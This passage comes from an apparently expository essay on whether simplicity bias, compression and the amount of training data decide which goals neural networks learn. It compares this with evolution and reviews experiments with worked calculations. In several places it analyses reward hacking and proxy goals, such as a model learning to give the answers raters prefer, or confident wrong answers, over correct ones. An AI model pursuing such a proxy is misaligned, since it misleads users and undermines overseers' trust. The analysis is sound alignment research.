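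HalfCheetah provides modest evidence for the narrower claim that, when several methods earn similar rewards, a bottleneck may remove some that are fragile or peculiar to the training conditions. That would be useful to designers, and it is what Zador's suggestion about regularization would predict. But a proxy goal can be both robust and compact. "Go to the end of the level" does not depend on finely tuned weights or a quirk of the physics, so there is no reason to expect a bottleneck to remove it as it may have removed tumbling.

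### Starting weights that evolve without compression

The artificial genome also differs from a real one in how it acquires information. In step 2 of the algorithm, the generator copies weights that the task network has just learned, so anything an agent learns in one round can enter the genome in the next. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this inheritance of acquired traits is Lamarckian and biologically unrealistic, but they argue that the net effect is similar to Darwinian evolution.

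That may be true for skills such as running. It is less convincing for motives, because some proposed obstacles to a human fitness goal arise from how hard it is to get learned concepts into the genome at all. The artificial genome does not have this difficulty, so it is a cleaner test of genome size alone but a poor model of how human motives arose.

Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, removed this feedback from learning to inheritance. In their method, which uses no compression, each network inherits a full set of starting weights, trains briefly, and receives a fitness score for its performance after training. The best three networks in each generation become parents, and their offspring inherit their pre-training weights with small random changes. Selection therefore favours starting weights that lead to good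 performance after training, whereas E₀ rewards weights that perform well with no learning.

In one task, networks had to learn facts about items, such as that a canary can fly. Networks with random starting weights needed an average of 1,597 passes through the data to reach the target, while networks evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148. Performance on the task had not improved over those generations, so the benefit appeared only with longer training.

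In a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, evolved networks kept the pole up for about 5 of a possible 1,000 time steps, no better than untrained ones. Yet when Midler and Vazquez tested the evolved networks in randomly chosen situations, the networks pushed in the same direction as successful ones more often than chance.

The tenfold gain in the canary task came without any limit on genome size, so the quick adaptation of the compressed cheetahs does not by itself show that compression was responsible. Any procedure that selects or refines starting weights over many rounds might have a similar effect.

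This comparison has limits, because Midler and Vazquez evolved and tested their networks on the same task, while the cheetahs had to cope with a change in gravity. The journal eLife, which published the preprint with its reviews, rates the evidence as "incomplete". One reviewer asks for a control in which networks repeatedly train for a few steps and receive random noise, with no selection among them. Without that control, it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from evolution and how much from repeated short bursts of training. The same question applies to HalfCheetah, which also combined repeated training with compression. Midler and Vazquez did not test for reward hacking, so we don't know whether a cheetah with evolved but uncompressed starting weights would run or tumble.

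## Why gradient descent tends to find simple functions

Gradient descent usually finds relatively simple functions, even though its update rule contains no term for simplicity and a network with enough spare weights could lower its loss by memorising every example. Researchers have proposed three reasons: simple functions take up more of the space of possible weights, gradient descent learns simple patterns earlier, and training tends to keep weights small. There is evidence for all three, but "simple" means something different in each, and none clearly amounts to a preference for short descriptions.

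### Many weight settings for one function

Suppose a single artificial neuron has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero, and 0 otherwise. If w₁, w₂ and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 possible settings. There are 16 possible functions from the two inputs to a 0 or a 1. Picking one of these functions at random would give "always 0" one time in 16, but picking the weights at random gives it 12 times in 27. Another 4 settings give "always 1", and the remaining 11 each give a different function.

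"Always 0" is so common because it leaves most of the weights free. When b is −1, eight of the nine combinations of w₁ and w₂ keep the neuron off.

Computer programs show why the advantage might be exponential. Suppose a machine with 100 bits of memory reads a program from the start of the memory and ignores whatever comes after it. A 20-bit program leaves 80 bits free, so 2⁸⁰ memory settings run it. A 60-bit program leaves 40 bits free, so 2⁴⁰ settings run it. A random setting is therefore 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, times more likely to run the 20-bit program.

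Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, describe a similar pattern in neural networks. Let P(f) be the probability that a network computes the function f when its weights are random, as they are at the start of training. Then, approximately,

P(f) ≲ 2^(−a·K(f) + b),

where K(f) is the complexity of f, and a and b are constants that do not depend on f. As a substitute for Kolmogorov complexity, they use a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens data by finding repeated patterns.

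The formula gives only an upper bound on a function's probability, so complex functions must be unlikely, but simple functions can be unlikely too. For example, "exactly one input is on" is a short phrase in English, yet none of the 27 settings of the single neuron computes it.

Mingard and colleagues studied functions that map seven binary inputs to one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function is a list of 128 outputs, and there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3×10³⁸, such lists. Most of them look random. The researchers set the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time.

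The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. In a network with a strong simplicity bias, the probability of each function falls at about the same rate, so the two effects cancel and the network is about as likely to start with a function of low complexity as with one of high complexity. By contrast, a function picked uniformly at random would almost never be simple.

Mingard and colleagues tested whether this bias matters for training by weakening it. They used networks whose neurons apply tanh, an S-shaped response curve, because in these networks a wider spread of starting weights makes complex functions more likely. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the other 64. About 2×10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set perfectly, and a learner that picked one of them at random would do no better than chance on the test. When the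 target function was simple, networks whose starting weights had a standard deviation of 1 did well, and those with a standard deviation of 8 did much worse. Both kinds did poorly on very complex targets.

Mingard and colleagues estimate that even in the networks with widely spread weights, where the bias was weaker, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times more likely than average. This was still too little to make a simple function the likely result, because complex functions outnumber simple ones by an even larger factor.

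Under the strong bias, the function that networks learned most often was usually simpler than the target. A bias towards simplicity can therefore lead a network to learn too simple a function, even when the network fits all its training data.

### How much gradient descent adds

These probabilities describe networks before training. Mingard and colleagues combined them with the training data and predicted fairly accurately which functions gradient descent would find, at least in this small system. If that held in general, gradient descent itself would hardly matter, because setting the weights at random repeatedly until they fit the data should produce a network that generalises about as well as a trained one.

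The volume hypothesis holds that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up much more of weight space than those that generalise badly. Tests of it have disagreed. Peleg and Hein found in 2024 that guessing weights at random produced networks that generalised worse than those trained by gradient descent, but they used at most 32 training examples. Yang and colleagues used far more data and found that typical networks that fit the data often generalised as well as trained ones.

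Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested whether the amount of data explains the disagreement. Their networks have between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. Finding a setting of the weights that fits hundreds of images by guessing would take far too long, so they used the Wang-Landau algorithm from statistical physics to estimate how many settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy. The algorithm flips a few weights at a time and penalizes moves to combinations that have already come up often. Once all combinations come up about equally often, the size of each one's penalty shows how common it is among the weight settings. Some runs took more than 600 hours.

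The table gives test accuracy for the smallest network, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

| Training images | Digits: random weights that fit | Digits: gradient descent | Clothing: random weights that fit | Clothing: gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

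Chance accuracy is 10% in both cases, so the shape of the weight space by itself accounts for much of the accuracy. The advantage of gradient descent shrank with more data in most comparisons, but for a deeper network trained on digits it grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images. With 600 images, gradient descent was still 5 to 14 points ahead across the three networks and two sets of images.

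It is unclear whether that remaining advantage is related to simplicity. Pakman and colleagues measured the functions' accuracy, not their complexity, and networks with two-valued weights differ from the networks people normally train.

### Simple patterns first

Gradient descent could add a bias of its own through the order in which it learns. This is easiest to see in a linear model, where the error splits into separate parts. Each training step multiplies one part by

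1 − ηλ,

where η is the step size and λ measures how strongly the weights affect that part of the error. With η at 0.1, a part with λ = 1 shrinks to about 0.5% of its original size in 50 steps. A part with λ = 0.01 is still at 95%.

Deep networks, though nonlinear, often learn in a similar order. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which networks learned the coarse structure of their data before they memorised noise. Networks also tend to learn the slowly varying parts of a function before the fine detail.

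The order in which a network learns patterns matters most when two patterns fit the training data equally well. Once the network has learned one of them, the loss is low, so training puts little pressure on it to learn the other.

According to *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance*, a simple solution to a hard problem probably relies on superficial features that stop working outside the training context. It proposes using a small network to detect such shortcuts. If a small network does well on a task that ought to be hard, the data probably contain a shortcut.

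But networks do not always learn the simple solution first. In an effect called grokking, a network memorises its training examples and only much later finds the general rule. Zhang and colleagues studied this with division modulo 97, which is arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours. They trained a network on 30% of the 9,312 possible problems. A table of the training answers takes about 18,000 bits, at 6.6 bits each, while a short program can compute them all. The network learned the equivalent of the table before it learned the rule.

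### Small weights

Pressure towards small weights can move a network from a memorised table of answers to a general rule. This pressure usually comes from weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly after each training step. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, notes that weight decay alone can cause this change after a network has memorised its data, with no new examples. The randomness of training steps and the common practice of stopping training early also favour small weights.

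Musat proves a link between small weights and short programs. For a function f,

min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂K(f), as K(f) → ∞.

θ is the list of weights, and δ is the gap between neighbouring values that a weight may take. ‖θ‖ₚᵖ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, each raised to the power p, so p = 2 gives the sum of squares. The minimum is over all networks that compute f. If every nonzero weight is +δ or −δ, the left side is the number of nonzero weights.

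The proof has two halves. The first goes from networks to programs. A fixed-precision weight can hold only a few bits, so most of the information in a large network with such weights lies in which connections exist. Locating each of the N nonzero weights takes about log₂N bits, so describing the whole network takes roughly N·log₂N bits. A program of about that length can therefore simulate it. The second half goes from programs to networks. Musat stores a program in the pattern of a network's connections and adds a small circuit that reads the pattern and runs the program.

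For a function whose shortest program takes a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 nonzero weights. Solving N·log₂N = 1,000,000 directly gives about 63,000. The figures differ because the theorem is exact only in the limit of infinite complexity and ignores terms that still matter at a million bits.

The theorem also requires a network that applies the same layers repeatedly, has memory that can grow without limit, and is free to take any size. Ordinary image classifiers do not meet these conditions. Language models that write out intermediate reasoning steps come closer, because writing and rereading those steps acts as a loop.

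A more serious limitation is that the theorem concerns the smallest weights that could compute a function, not the weights that training finds. Musat shows that a network with the lowest possible sum of loss and weight penalty would compress its data almost as well as any program could, if the penalty has a suitable strength and the task is complex enough, but the proof doesn't guarantee that gradient descent finds such a network.

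The theorem does not extend easily to random weights either. Musat considers very large looped networks with independent random weights. Either almost none of them have small weights overall, or almost all of them never produce any output. Mingard and colleagues studied networks without loops, so this does not contradict their results, but it means the two arguments do not simply combine.

In practice, the total size of a network's weights can be a poor guide to how well it generalises. Zhang and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet18 with 27 different combinations of settings. Networks with larger weights tended to have smaller gaps between training and test accuracy, the opposite of what one might expect. This is compatible with the theorem because one can often rescale a network's weights without changing the function it computes, so their measured size can be far above the minimum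 for that function.

### Does ordinary training minimise description length?

A direct way to answer this is to start a network at a short, exact solution and see whether training keeps it there. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, using small artificial languages such as strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, and strings of correctly matched brackets. For each language, they found or built a small network that predicts the next symbol with exactly the right probabilities.

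They measure description length with a two-part code, which first describes a model and then describes what the model fails to predict. The total length is

|H| + |D:H|,

where |H| is the number of bits needed to describe the network, and |D:H| is the number of further bits needed to specify the data, given the network's predictions. Their code writes each weight as a fraction. A weight of 1/10 is cheap, while 0.02234 is expensive because it becomes 1117/50,000.

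Abudy and colleagues then ran gradient descent from the exact solutions, with and without a penalty on squared weights, a close relative of weight decay. The last column below shows how far the networks' average prediction loss on test strings exceeded the theoretical optimum.

| Language | Bits for the weights at the start | After plain gradient descent | After gradient descent with the penalty | Excess test cost: start / plain / penalty |
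|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's, then as many b's | 274 | 5,524 | 5,610 | 0.1% / 0.2% / 0.3% |
| a's, then as many b's, then as many c's | 599 | 20,043 | 19,909 | 0.0% / 0.1% / 2.1% |
| Matched brackets | 148 | 4,876 | 4,874 | 0.8% / 1.0% / 4.4% |

For the first language, plain gradient descent shortened the description of the training data by less than 3 bits and lengthened the description of the weights by about 5,250 bits. A learner that minimised the total length of the two-part code would not have made that change. For all three languages, training moved the network away from the exact solution, which is not a local minimum of the loss that ordinary training uses.

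The growth in bits overstates the change, though. If gradient descent moves a weight from 0.1 to 0.1003, the fraction becomes 1003/10,000, which takes many more bits but hardly affects what the network does. After plain gradient descent, test performance was almost unchanged. A code that rounded the weights might show little growth. The experiment is strong evidence that gradient descent does not keep the description of the weights short in this code, but weaker evidence that it makes the function itself more complicated.

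Abudy and colleagues could not use description length as a penalty in gradient descent, because it changes in jumps and has no slope to follow. They instead used a genetic algorithm to compare penalties, changing networks at random and keeping those with better scores. In a miniature version of English, the description-length penalty produced a network 2.0% above the optimum. A penalty on squared weights gave 21.0%, and a cap on network size alone gave 39.4%. In the three languages from the table, the description-length penalty kept the exact networks or ones that performed almost identically.

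The algorithm did not always preserve exactness. In a language with two kinds of brackets, it cut the network from 579 bits to 327, and the excess test cost rose from zero to 2.0%. The shorter network needed only about 9 more bits to describe the training data, so the total length under the two-part code fell. A strong preference for short descriptions can thus replace an exact rule with an approximation that fits the training data nearly as well. When the algorithm could change the network's weights but not its layout, it found a 490-bit network with no loss of accuracy.

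Zhang and colleagues provide a different sort of evidence that ordinary training leaves room for simpler solutions. They follow a network's output along a straight line between two data points and fit a polynomial to it. A wavier output needs higher powers, so they measure complexity as the average power, weighting each power by the size of its coefficient. Adding a penalty on this measure improved generalisation in image classification, text classification and reinforcement learning. The penalty would have had little effect if ordinary training already found the fitting function that was simplest by this measure.

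### The choice of code and the choice of network

These experiments use at least three measures of simplicity: compressed length, bits in the weights, and the waviness of the output. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, argue that there is no special reason to treat any such measure as the right one. Description length depends on the code used to write the description, and counting adjustable numbers doesn't avoid the problem. The formula sin(αx) has only one adjustable number, α, yet it can produce any pattern of positive and negative values on any number of suitably chosen points.

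Their main criticism concerns why simplicity should help a network generalise. Classical learning theory has a theorem that if a learner chooses from a sufficiently limited class of functions, its accuracy on the training data is probably close to its accuracy on new data. The functions themselves need not be simple, because the same guarantee holds for a small class of very complicated functions. Modern networks can fit almost any labels, even random ones, so this theorem does not explain why they generalise. Researchers have turned instead to the simplicity of the particular function that a network learns, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem connecting this simplicity to generalisation.

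Musat's paper derives a limit on test error from the size of a network's weights. Guarantees of this type hold for any code that someone fixes before seeing the data, but they are useful only if a network with a short description in that code fits the data, which is an assumption about the task. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the same objection to similar guarantees based on compression.

The criticism leaves open whether networks prefer some functions to others, but it undermines the inference that, because networks prefer simple functions and generalise well, the simple function is probably the right one. Networks may do well on photographs because their preferences happen to suit photographs. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite Teney and colleagues, who trace the bias to ReLU, a common activation function that outputs zero for negative inputs. Teney and colleagues find the bias close to ideal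 for classifying images but poorly suited to some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data.

Reinforcement learning offers a good example of how much network design matters. In *SimBa*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues changed the network inside standard algorithms and left the rest of the training method much the same. Their design rescales the inputs and internal signals to a steady range. It also has residual connections, which carry a signal past a group of layers so that those layers only need to add a correction.

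They measure complexity by treating a network's output as a picture and splitting it into waves of different frequencies k:

c(f) = Σ k·f̃(k) / Σ f̃(k),

where f̃(k) is the strength of the waves with frequency k. A picture with a lot of fine detail has a high c. The simplicity score is the average of 1/c over 100 networks with random starting weights.

On difficult tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs, adding residual connections to a plain network raised its average reward by about 50 points, rescaling its internal signals raised it by 150, and the full design, which includes both, raised it by 550. On three humanoid tasks, plain networks got worse as they grew from 0.1 million to 17 million weights, while the full design kept improving.

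Lee and colleagues attribute the gains to simplicity bias, but their evidence is a correlation. They measured simplicity in untrained networks with just two inputs, and the same changes also make training more stable, which could raise rewards on its own. A safer conclusion is that two networks with the same training algorithm can start with quite different biases toward simple functions.

By their measure, how simple a function is for a network can differ greatly from how short its description is. A fine checkerboard takes one line of code to generate but counts as complex because it is all fine detail. A landscape of smooth, randomly placed hills counts as simple, although listing the hills could take thousands of bits.

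### What arguments about goals can assume

Many functions can fit the same training data, and it is reasonable to assume that a typical network is strongly biased towards those that are simple for its architecture. The evidence is strongest for small classifiers. Applying it to a large language model, or to an agent with goals, is an extrapolation.

As in the coin game, the bias favors the goal that is simpler for the network, which may not be the one that is shorter in English. Training may not find the simplest goal available, since a network can settle on whatever it learned first. Enough data can also force a network to learn something complex, so the bias is not a hard limit on length.

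In reinforcement learning, unlike in the experiments with fixed data, an agent's behaviour determines what it experiences next. If it learns early to head for the end of each level, it may rarely see what happens when it goes elsewhere, and so may never gather the data that would favour a different goal. A weak initial preference for a simple strategy could then have a lasting effect, even if the agent could easily have learned a more complex one.

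## A price on complexity compared with a fixed limit

A genome has a fixed limit on how much it can encode. If a motive needs more bits than the genome has room for, selection cannot build it in, however much it would help the animal. Simplicity bias works more like a penalty on complexity. A network can still learn something complex if that improves its fit to the training data enough to outweigh the penalty, and the improvement counts for more as the data grow. The network can therefore learn a complex intended goal if it has enough of the right data.

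Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, work out how much data that takes. They imagine a learner that chooses whichever model gives the shortest two-part code for its training data. On average, a model p then costs

cost(p) = L(p) + N·d(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits that describe the model, N is the number of training examples, and d(p) is the number of bits per example that the model wastes through imperfect prediction. Part of each example may be unpredictable even in principle, but that part costs the same under every model and drops out of the comparison.

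The formula concerns networks that label data. It extends to goals if we treat each goal as a prediction of which action training will reward, so that a goal wastes bits whenever it points to the wrong action. Suppose one goal is simple and another is complex but predicts the rewards better. Their costs are equal when

L(simple) + N·d(simple) = L(complex) + N·d(complex),

and solving for N gives the crossover point:

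N* = [L(complex) − L(simple)] / [d(simple) − d(complex)].

So N* is the number of extra bits in the complex goal divided by the bits it saves per example. The complex goal takes fewer bits in total only when there are more than N* examples.

In a hypothetical case, a proxy goal needs 1,000 bits and wastes 0.01 bits per example, while the intended goal needs 5,000 bits and wastes none. The intended goal needs 4,000 more bits but saves 0.01 bits per example, so N* is 4,000 / 0.01 = 400,000.

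| Training examples | Total cost of the proxy | Total cost of the intended goal |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2,000 bits | 5,000 bits |
| 400,000 | 5,000 bits | 5,000 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 11,000 bits | 5,000 bits |

Under a fixed limit of 1,000 bits, the proxy would win in every row.

The proxy could waste an average of 0.01 bits per example if the two goals lead to the same action in 999 examples out of 1,000 and, in the remaining one, the proxy gives the rewarded action a probability of only about one in 1,000, which wastes 10 bits. Among 400,000 examples, 400 would then distinguish the goals, and the bits wasted on them would add up to 4,000, the whole difference in complexity. If the designers sought out such cases until they made up a tenth of the data, 4,000 examples would be enough.

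With a fixed amount of data, a penalty on complexity can look like a fixed limit. Suppose the intended goal saves 0.01 bits per example compared with the proxy. Over a million examples it saves 10,000 bits, so if its description is 20,000 bits longer, the penalty still favors the proxy, just as if the intended goal had been too long to fit into a genome. But the extra length the penalty allows grows with the amount of data and with how much the goal improves the fit, whereas the genome's capacity is the same for every motive, regardless of how useful it is.

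### When more data does not help

If the proxy is never wrong in training, the intended goal fits the examples no better than the proxy does, so the denominator in the formula is zero and N* is infinite. If the slippers were always by the front door, the family could give the dog a million biscuits without favouring either goal. Whichever goal is simpler for the learner keeps its advantage, however many examples there are. In this case a price on complexity has the same effect as a fixed limit, and the only remedy is an example where the proxy is wrong, such as slippers under the bed.

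In another variant, the rewards are flawed. Suppose people rate a model's answers, and in one case out of 200 they prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. The intended goal, "answer correctly", fails to predict the rating in those cases. At 10 bits a time, it wastes 0.05 bits per example on average. A proxy such as "give the answer that the raters will prefer" wastes nothing, but it has to include a description of the raters' weaknesses. If the intended goal takes 5,000 bits and the proxy 15,000, then

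N* = 10,000 / 0.05 = 200,000.

Simplicity bias favours the intended goal below 200,000 examples, but beyond that, further data favour the proxy. The proxy gains this advantage only if the raters' mistakes follow a pattern, because neither goal can predict random mistakes and both incur the same penalty for them.

Marty and colleagues combine the two kinds of crossover and conclude that a network may learn the robust solution only within a certain range of dataset sizes. Here is an invented case with three candidates:

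| Candidate | Description | Bits wasted per example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple proxy | 1,000 bits | 0.06 |
| Intended goal | 5,000 bits | 0.02 |
| Complex proxy | 25,000 bits | 0 |

The intended goal has the lowest total penalty of the three between 100,000 examples (4,000 / 0.04) and a million (20,000 / 0.02). The simple proxy has the lowest penalty with fewer examples, and the complex proxy has the lowest with more.

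Such a range does not always exist. If the complex proxy took only 6,000 bits, it would overtake the intended goal at 50,000 examples, before the intended goal had overtaken the simple proxy. The learner would then switch directly from the simple proxy to the complex one at about 83,000 examples, and would not choose the intended goal with any amount of data.

### A test with coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested the crossover formula on a version of Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. The network has to decide whether each digit is 5 or higher. It can use the digit's shape, its colour, and in some experiments a watermark, which is a column of 32 black or white pixels along the right edge.

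The images belong to two groups. In one, green marks the low digits and red the high ones, and in the other the colours are reversed. Colour therefore helps only if one group is larger or the network can tell which group an image belongs to. The network can use the watermark to tell the groups apart, because each group has its own set of random patterns, but it has to memorise them.

In one experiment there was no watermark, and three quarters of the images came from one group, so colour alone gave the right answer 75% of the time. Shape could in principle give it every time. Networks trained on little data relied on colour, while those trained on more data relied on shape. The first worked example shows the same pattern, in which the more complex solution is favoured once there is enough data for its better accuracy to outweigh its added complexity.

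The other experiment resembles the case of flawed rewards. The groups were equal in size, so colour alone was useless, and the researchers reversed the labels of 15% of the images, so a network using only shape could be right at most 85% of the time. The colours followed the reversed labels, so a network that combined colour with the watermark could predict even the wrong labels, but it had to memorise 100 patterns to do so. Networks relied on shape most heavily at intermediate amounts of data, and with more data they relied on the watermark instead.

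To predict where the switches would occur, Marty and colleagues needed a description length for each solution. They estimated it by prequential coding, which measures how many bits a network wastes while it is still learning:

1. Train a network on a few examples and use its predictions to encode the labels of the next batch.
2. Add that batch to the training data, train a new network from scratch, and encode the batch after that.
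3. Continue until the predictions stop improving, then add up how many more bits the labels took than they would have taken with the final network.

The total is the estimated description length of the final network. For example, if the early networks wasted half a bit on each of the first 1,000 labels and nothing afterwards, the final network would have an estimated description length of 500 bits. The researchers measured each clue separately, on data where they had shuffled the other clues so that those clues predicted nothing.

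They then compared the predicted switches with what networks did when several clues were available. To see which clue a network relied on, they shuffled one clue at a time among the test images and measured the drop in accuracy. They varied how reliable the clues were and used between 1 and 100 watermark patterns per group. The correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976.

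The agreement is close, but under prequential coding a solution counts as simple if a network learns it quickly. The experiment therefore shows that we can predict which clue a network will prefer from how fast similar networks learn each clue alone. It is not independent evidence that networks prefer short programs. For arguments about goals, though, learning speed may be a more useful measure than program length.

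The setting was also simple, with small image classifiers that had two hidden layers and clues that were easy to separate. In the theory, the learner switches abruptly from one clue to another, but the real networks switched gradually and used a mixture near the switching point. Goals may overlap more than colour and shape do, and a system could end up pursuing a mixture of a proxy and the intended goal.

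### Transformers and a simulated mouse

Small transformers show a similar trade-off. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained them on tasks such as predicting the next ball drawn from an urn. Each sequence of draws came from one urn in a fixed collection. A network could memorise the urns and identify which one the draws came from, or it could estimate the mixture of balls from the draws so far, which works for any urn.

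The general method is simpler, but memorising fits the training data better. With a moderate number of urns, networks started close to the general method and moved towards memorisation as training continued. As with the flawed ratings, the bias towards simplicity only temporarily kept networks near the solution that works more widely.

Wurgaft and colleagues give the crossover as

N* = [ΔK^β / (γ·ΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

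N* is now a number of training steps. ΔK^β is the difference between the two methods' complexity penalties, and ΔL is the difference between their losses. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to the networks' behaviour. The exponent accounts for evidence building up more slowly than the number of steps. If α were 0.5, doubling the difference in penalties would quadruple the training needed, whereas in Marty and colleagues' formula the training needed would only double. When the two methods make nearly the same predictions, ΔL approaches zero and the general method can persist indefinitely.

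With the three fitted constants, the theory's estimates of how far each network had moved towards memorisation correlated at 0.98 or better with the measured positions in all three kinds of task. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the code and data for each method with ordinary compression programs. This measure doesn't depend on how fast a network learns, so their result partly fills the gap left by the experiment with digits. However, the support is not fully independent, because the fitted constant β sets the weight given to compressed size.

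β also fell as the networks became wider, so wider networks penalised complexity less. If this trend continues in large language models, they need less data than small ones to learn either a complex intended goal or a complex proxy.

For agents that learn from rewards, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, derive a crossover for an idealised learner. It prefers the policy, or way of choosing actions, with the lowest value of

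n·G + λ·log n.

Here n is the number of episodes and G is the regret, meaning how much reward the policy gives up compared with the best one. λ is a measure of complexity called the local learning coefficient, which is low when many nearby settings of the weights perform almost as well. The crossover between a simple policy and a complex one satisfies

n* / log n* = (difference in λ) / (difference in G).

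If λ differs by 50 and regret by 0.01, both invented numbers, n* is about 54,500 episodes. The complexity penalty in this formula grows slowly with the amount of data, as log n, while the benefit of lower regret grows faster and eventually outweighs it.

Elliott and colleagues looked for the same trade-off in a real network that controlled a simulated mouse on an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was most often in the top-left corner, though in some episodes it could be on any square. In a typical run, the mouse first moved up or left at random, regardless of where the cheese was. Later it headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if possible, and finally it went straight to the cheese. At each change, the regret dropped sharply and the estimate of λ rose.

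This fits the theory, but the proof covers only the idealised learner, and Elliott and colleagues say its exact relation to gradient descent is still an open problem. The formula also has the same limitation as the others. If the cheese were always in the corner, no number of episodes would favour a policy that tracked the cheese.

### Evolution and network training compared

Gopher's weights had room for hundreds of human genomes, but networks still have a fixed capacity. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, cites earlier research in which networks stored about 2 bits per weight. At that rate, a trillion weights would hold 2×10¹² bits. In pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). At roughly one bit of loss per token, memorising all that text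 would take more than 10¹³ bits, which exceeds the capacity of a trillion weights.

A language model has limited capacity, so it has to compress what it reads. But the limit applies to everything the model learns in total, and a goal of a few thousand or even a few million bits would take up a negligible share of it. The genome's capacity constrains motives more tightly only if they need a lot of innate detail, as a built-in model of heredity would.

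Simplicity bias in a network also penalises complexity in the learned goal itself. Any pressure towards short genetic descriptions acts instead on reward circuitry and wiring rules, so compact innate drives can still lead to complicated adult motives.

Training also supplies far more feedback than selection did. Those 10¹³ bits of text are 100,000 times Kimura's disputed estimate of the information selection added in 500 million years. The comparison is loose because most of the information in text has nothing to do with what a model pursues, but it suggests that training can support much more complexity than selection could, as long as the data bear on the right distinctions.

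One participant in the online debate over Pope's argument suspects that the step from genome to reward circuitry has a far weaker simplicity bias than network training. This reverses the usual view, in which the compression comes from the genome. On this view, a network's goals might relate to its training objective more straightforwardly than human goals relate to fitness.

The hundreds of innate signals that Byrnes proposes would be consistent with a weak bias, but nobody has measured the two biases on a common scale, so the suspicion is still a guess. The same participant thinks the next step, in which a child learns from its reward signals, is still a fair guide to how messy the results of training can be. For instance, the brain's visual system learns by predicting what it will see, but few people care about accurate visual predictions for their own sake.

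### One bit per episode

Some stages of training provide much less information than pretraining. After learning to predict text, language models often go through reinforcement learning, where a model may write thousands of tokens to solve a problem and receive a single score at the end. Thinking Machines estimates that policy gradient methods, which make the choices in successful attempts more likely, provide at most about one bit of information per attempt.

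The argument starts from the form of the update,

update = S × A.

S is the change in the weights that would make this attempt more likely, and A, the advantage, is how much better the attempt scored than expected. S depends only on the model and what it wrote, so only A can carry new information about what earns reward. If A has B possible values, it carries at most log₂B bits, which is one bit when an attempt can only succeed or fail.

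Each result provides at most one bit of information, and it provides the full bit when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, the average is about 0.08 bits, and a model that never succeeds learns nothing.

In one of the company's experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, so the scores contained at most about 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning, went through 5.3 million episodes, so it received at most about 5.3 million bits. These limits apply when each attempt gets a single pass-or-fail score. Scores for intermediate steps would provide more information, as would algorithms that also learn to predict their surroundings.

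This channel is narrow compared with pretraining, but it may be wide enough for goals. In the first worked example, the intended goal took only 4,000 more bits to describe than the proxy. If a model already represents a million possible goals, 20 bits are enough to pick one. Pretraining can supply most of a goal's content, just as experience taught the child what figs look like, and the reward has to supply only the rest. Marty and colleagues make the related point that pretraining lowers the description length of complex solutions before further training.

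Training seems more likely to provide too few bits about the goal than too few bits overall. If the slippers were always by the front door, a robot could learn a great deal about walking and grasping from 320,000 scores, while its goal still depended on its existing tendencies, including simplicity bias.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, argues that reinforcement learning works with so few bits because all of them concern success at the task, while most of the information in ordinary text prediction concerns details that don't affect the outcome. It notes that language models often improve markedly within ten steps of reinforcement learning. With 512 attempts per step, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, ten steps would provide at most 5,120 bits.

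It also notes that models improve less when they learn to predict the text of their own successful attempts, even though that training gets information from every token. It says reinforcement learning cannot teach language from scratch because it can move a model's weights only a short way from where pretraining left them. Such a small change in the weights can still change behaviour a lot.

The essay assumes that the reward captures exactly what the designers want. If it doesn't, the same efficiency could be harmful. For example, if confident wrong answers sometimes earn a high score, those scores also carry concentrated information about how to score well, and they push the model towards giving such answers.

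### Training thirteen numbers

Engineers can also impose a hard limit on how much training changes a model. LoRA, a common method, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Thinking Machines found that the smallest standard version, with about 3 million trained numbers for a model of 8 billion weights, did as well as training all the weights when the model learned mathematics by reinforcement learning. The company had expected this result because 3 million numbers can easily hold 320,000 bits.

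Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the addition much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each table of weights W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

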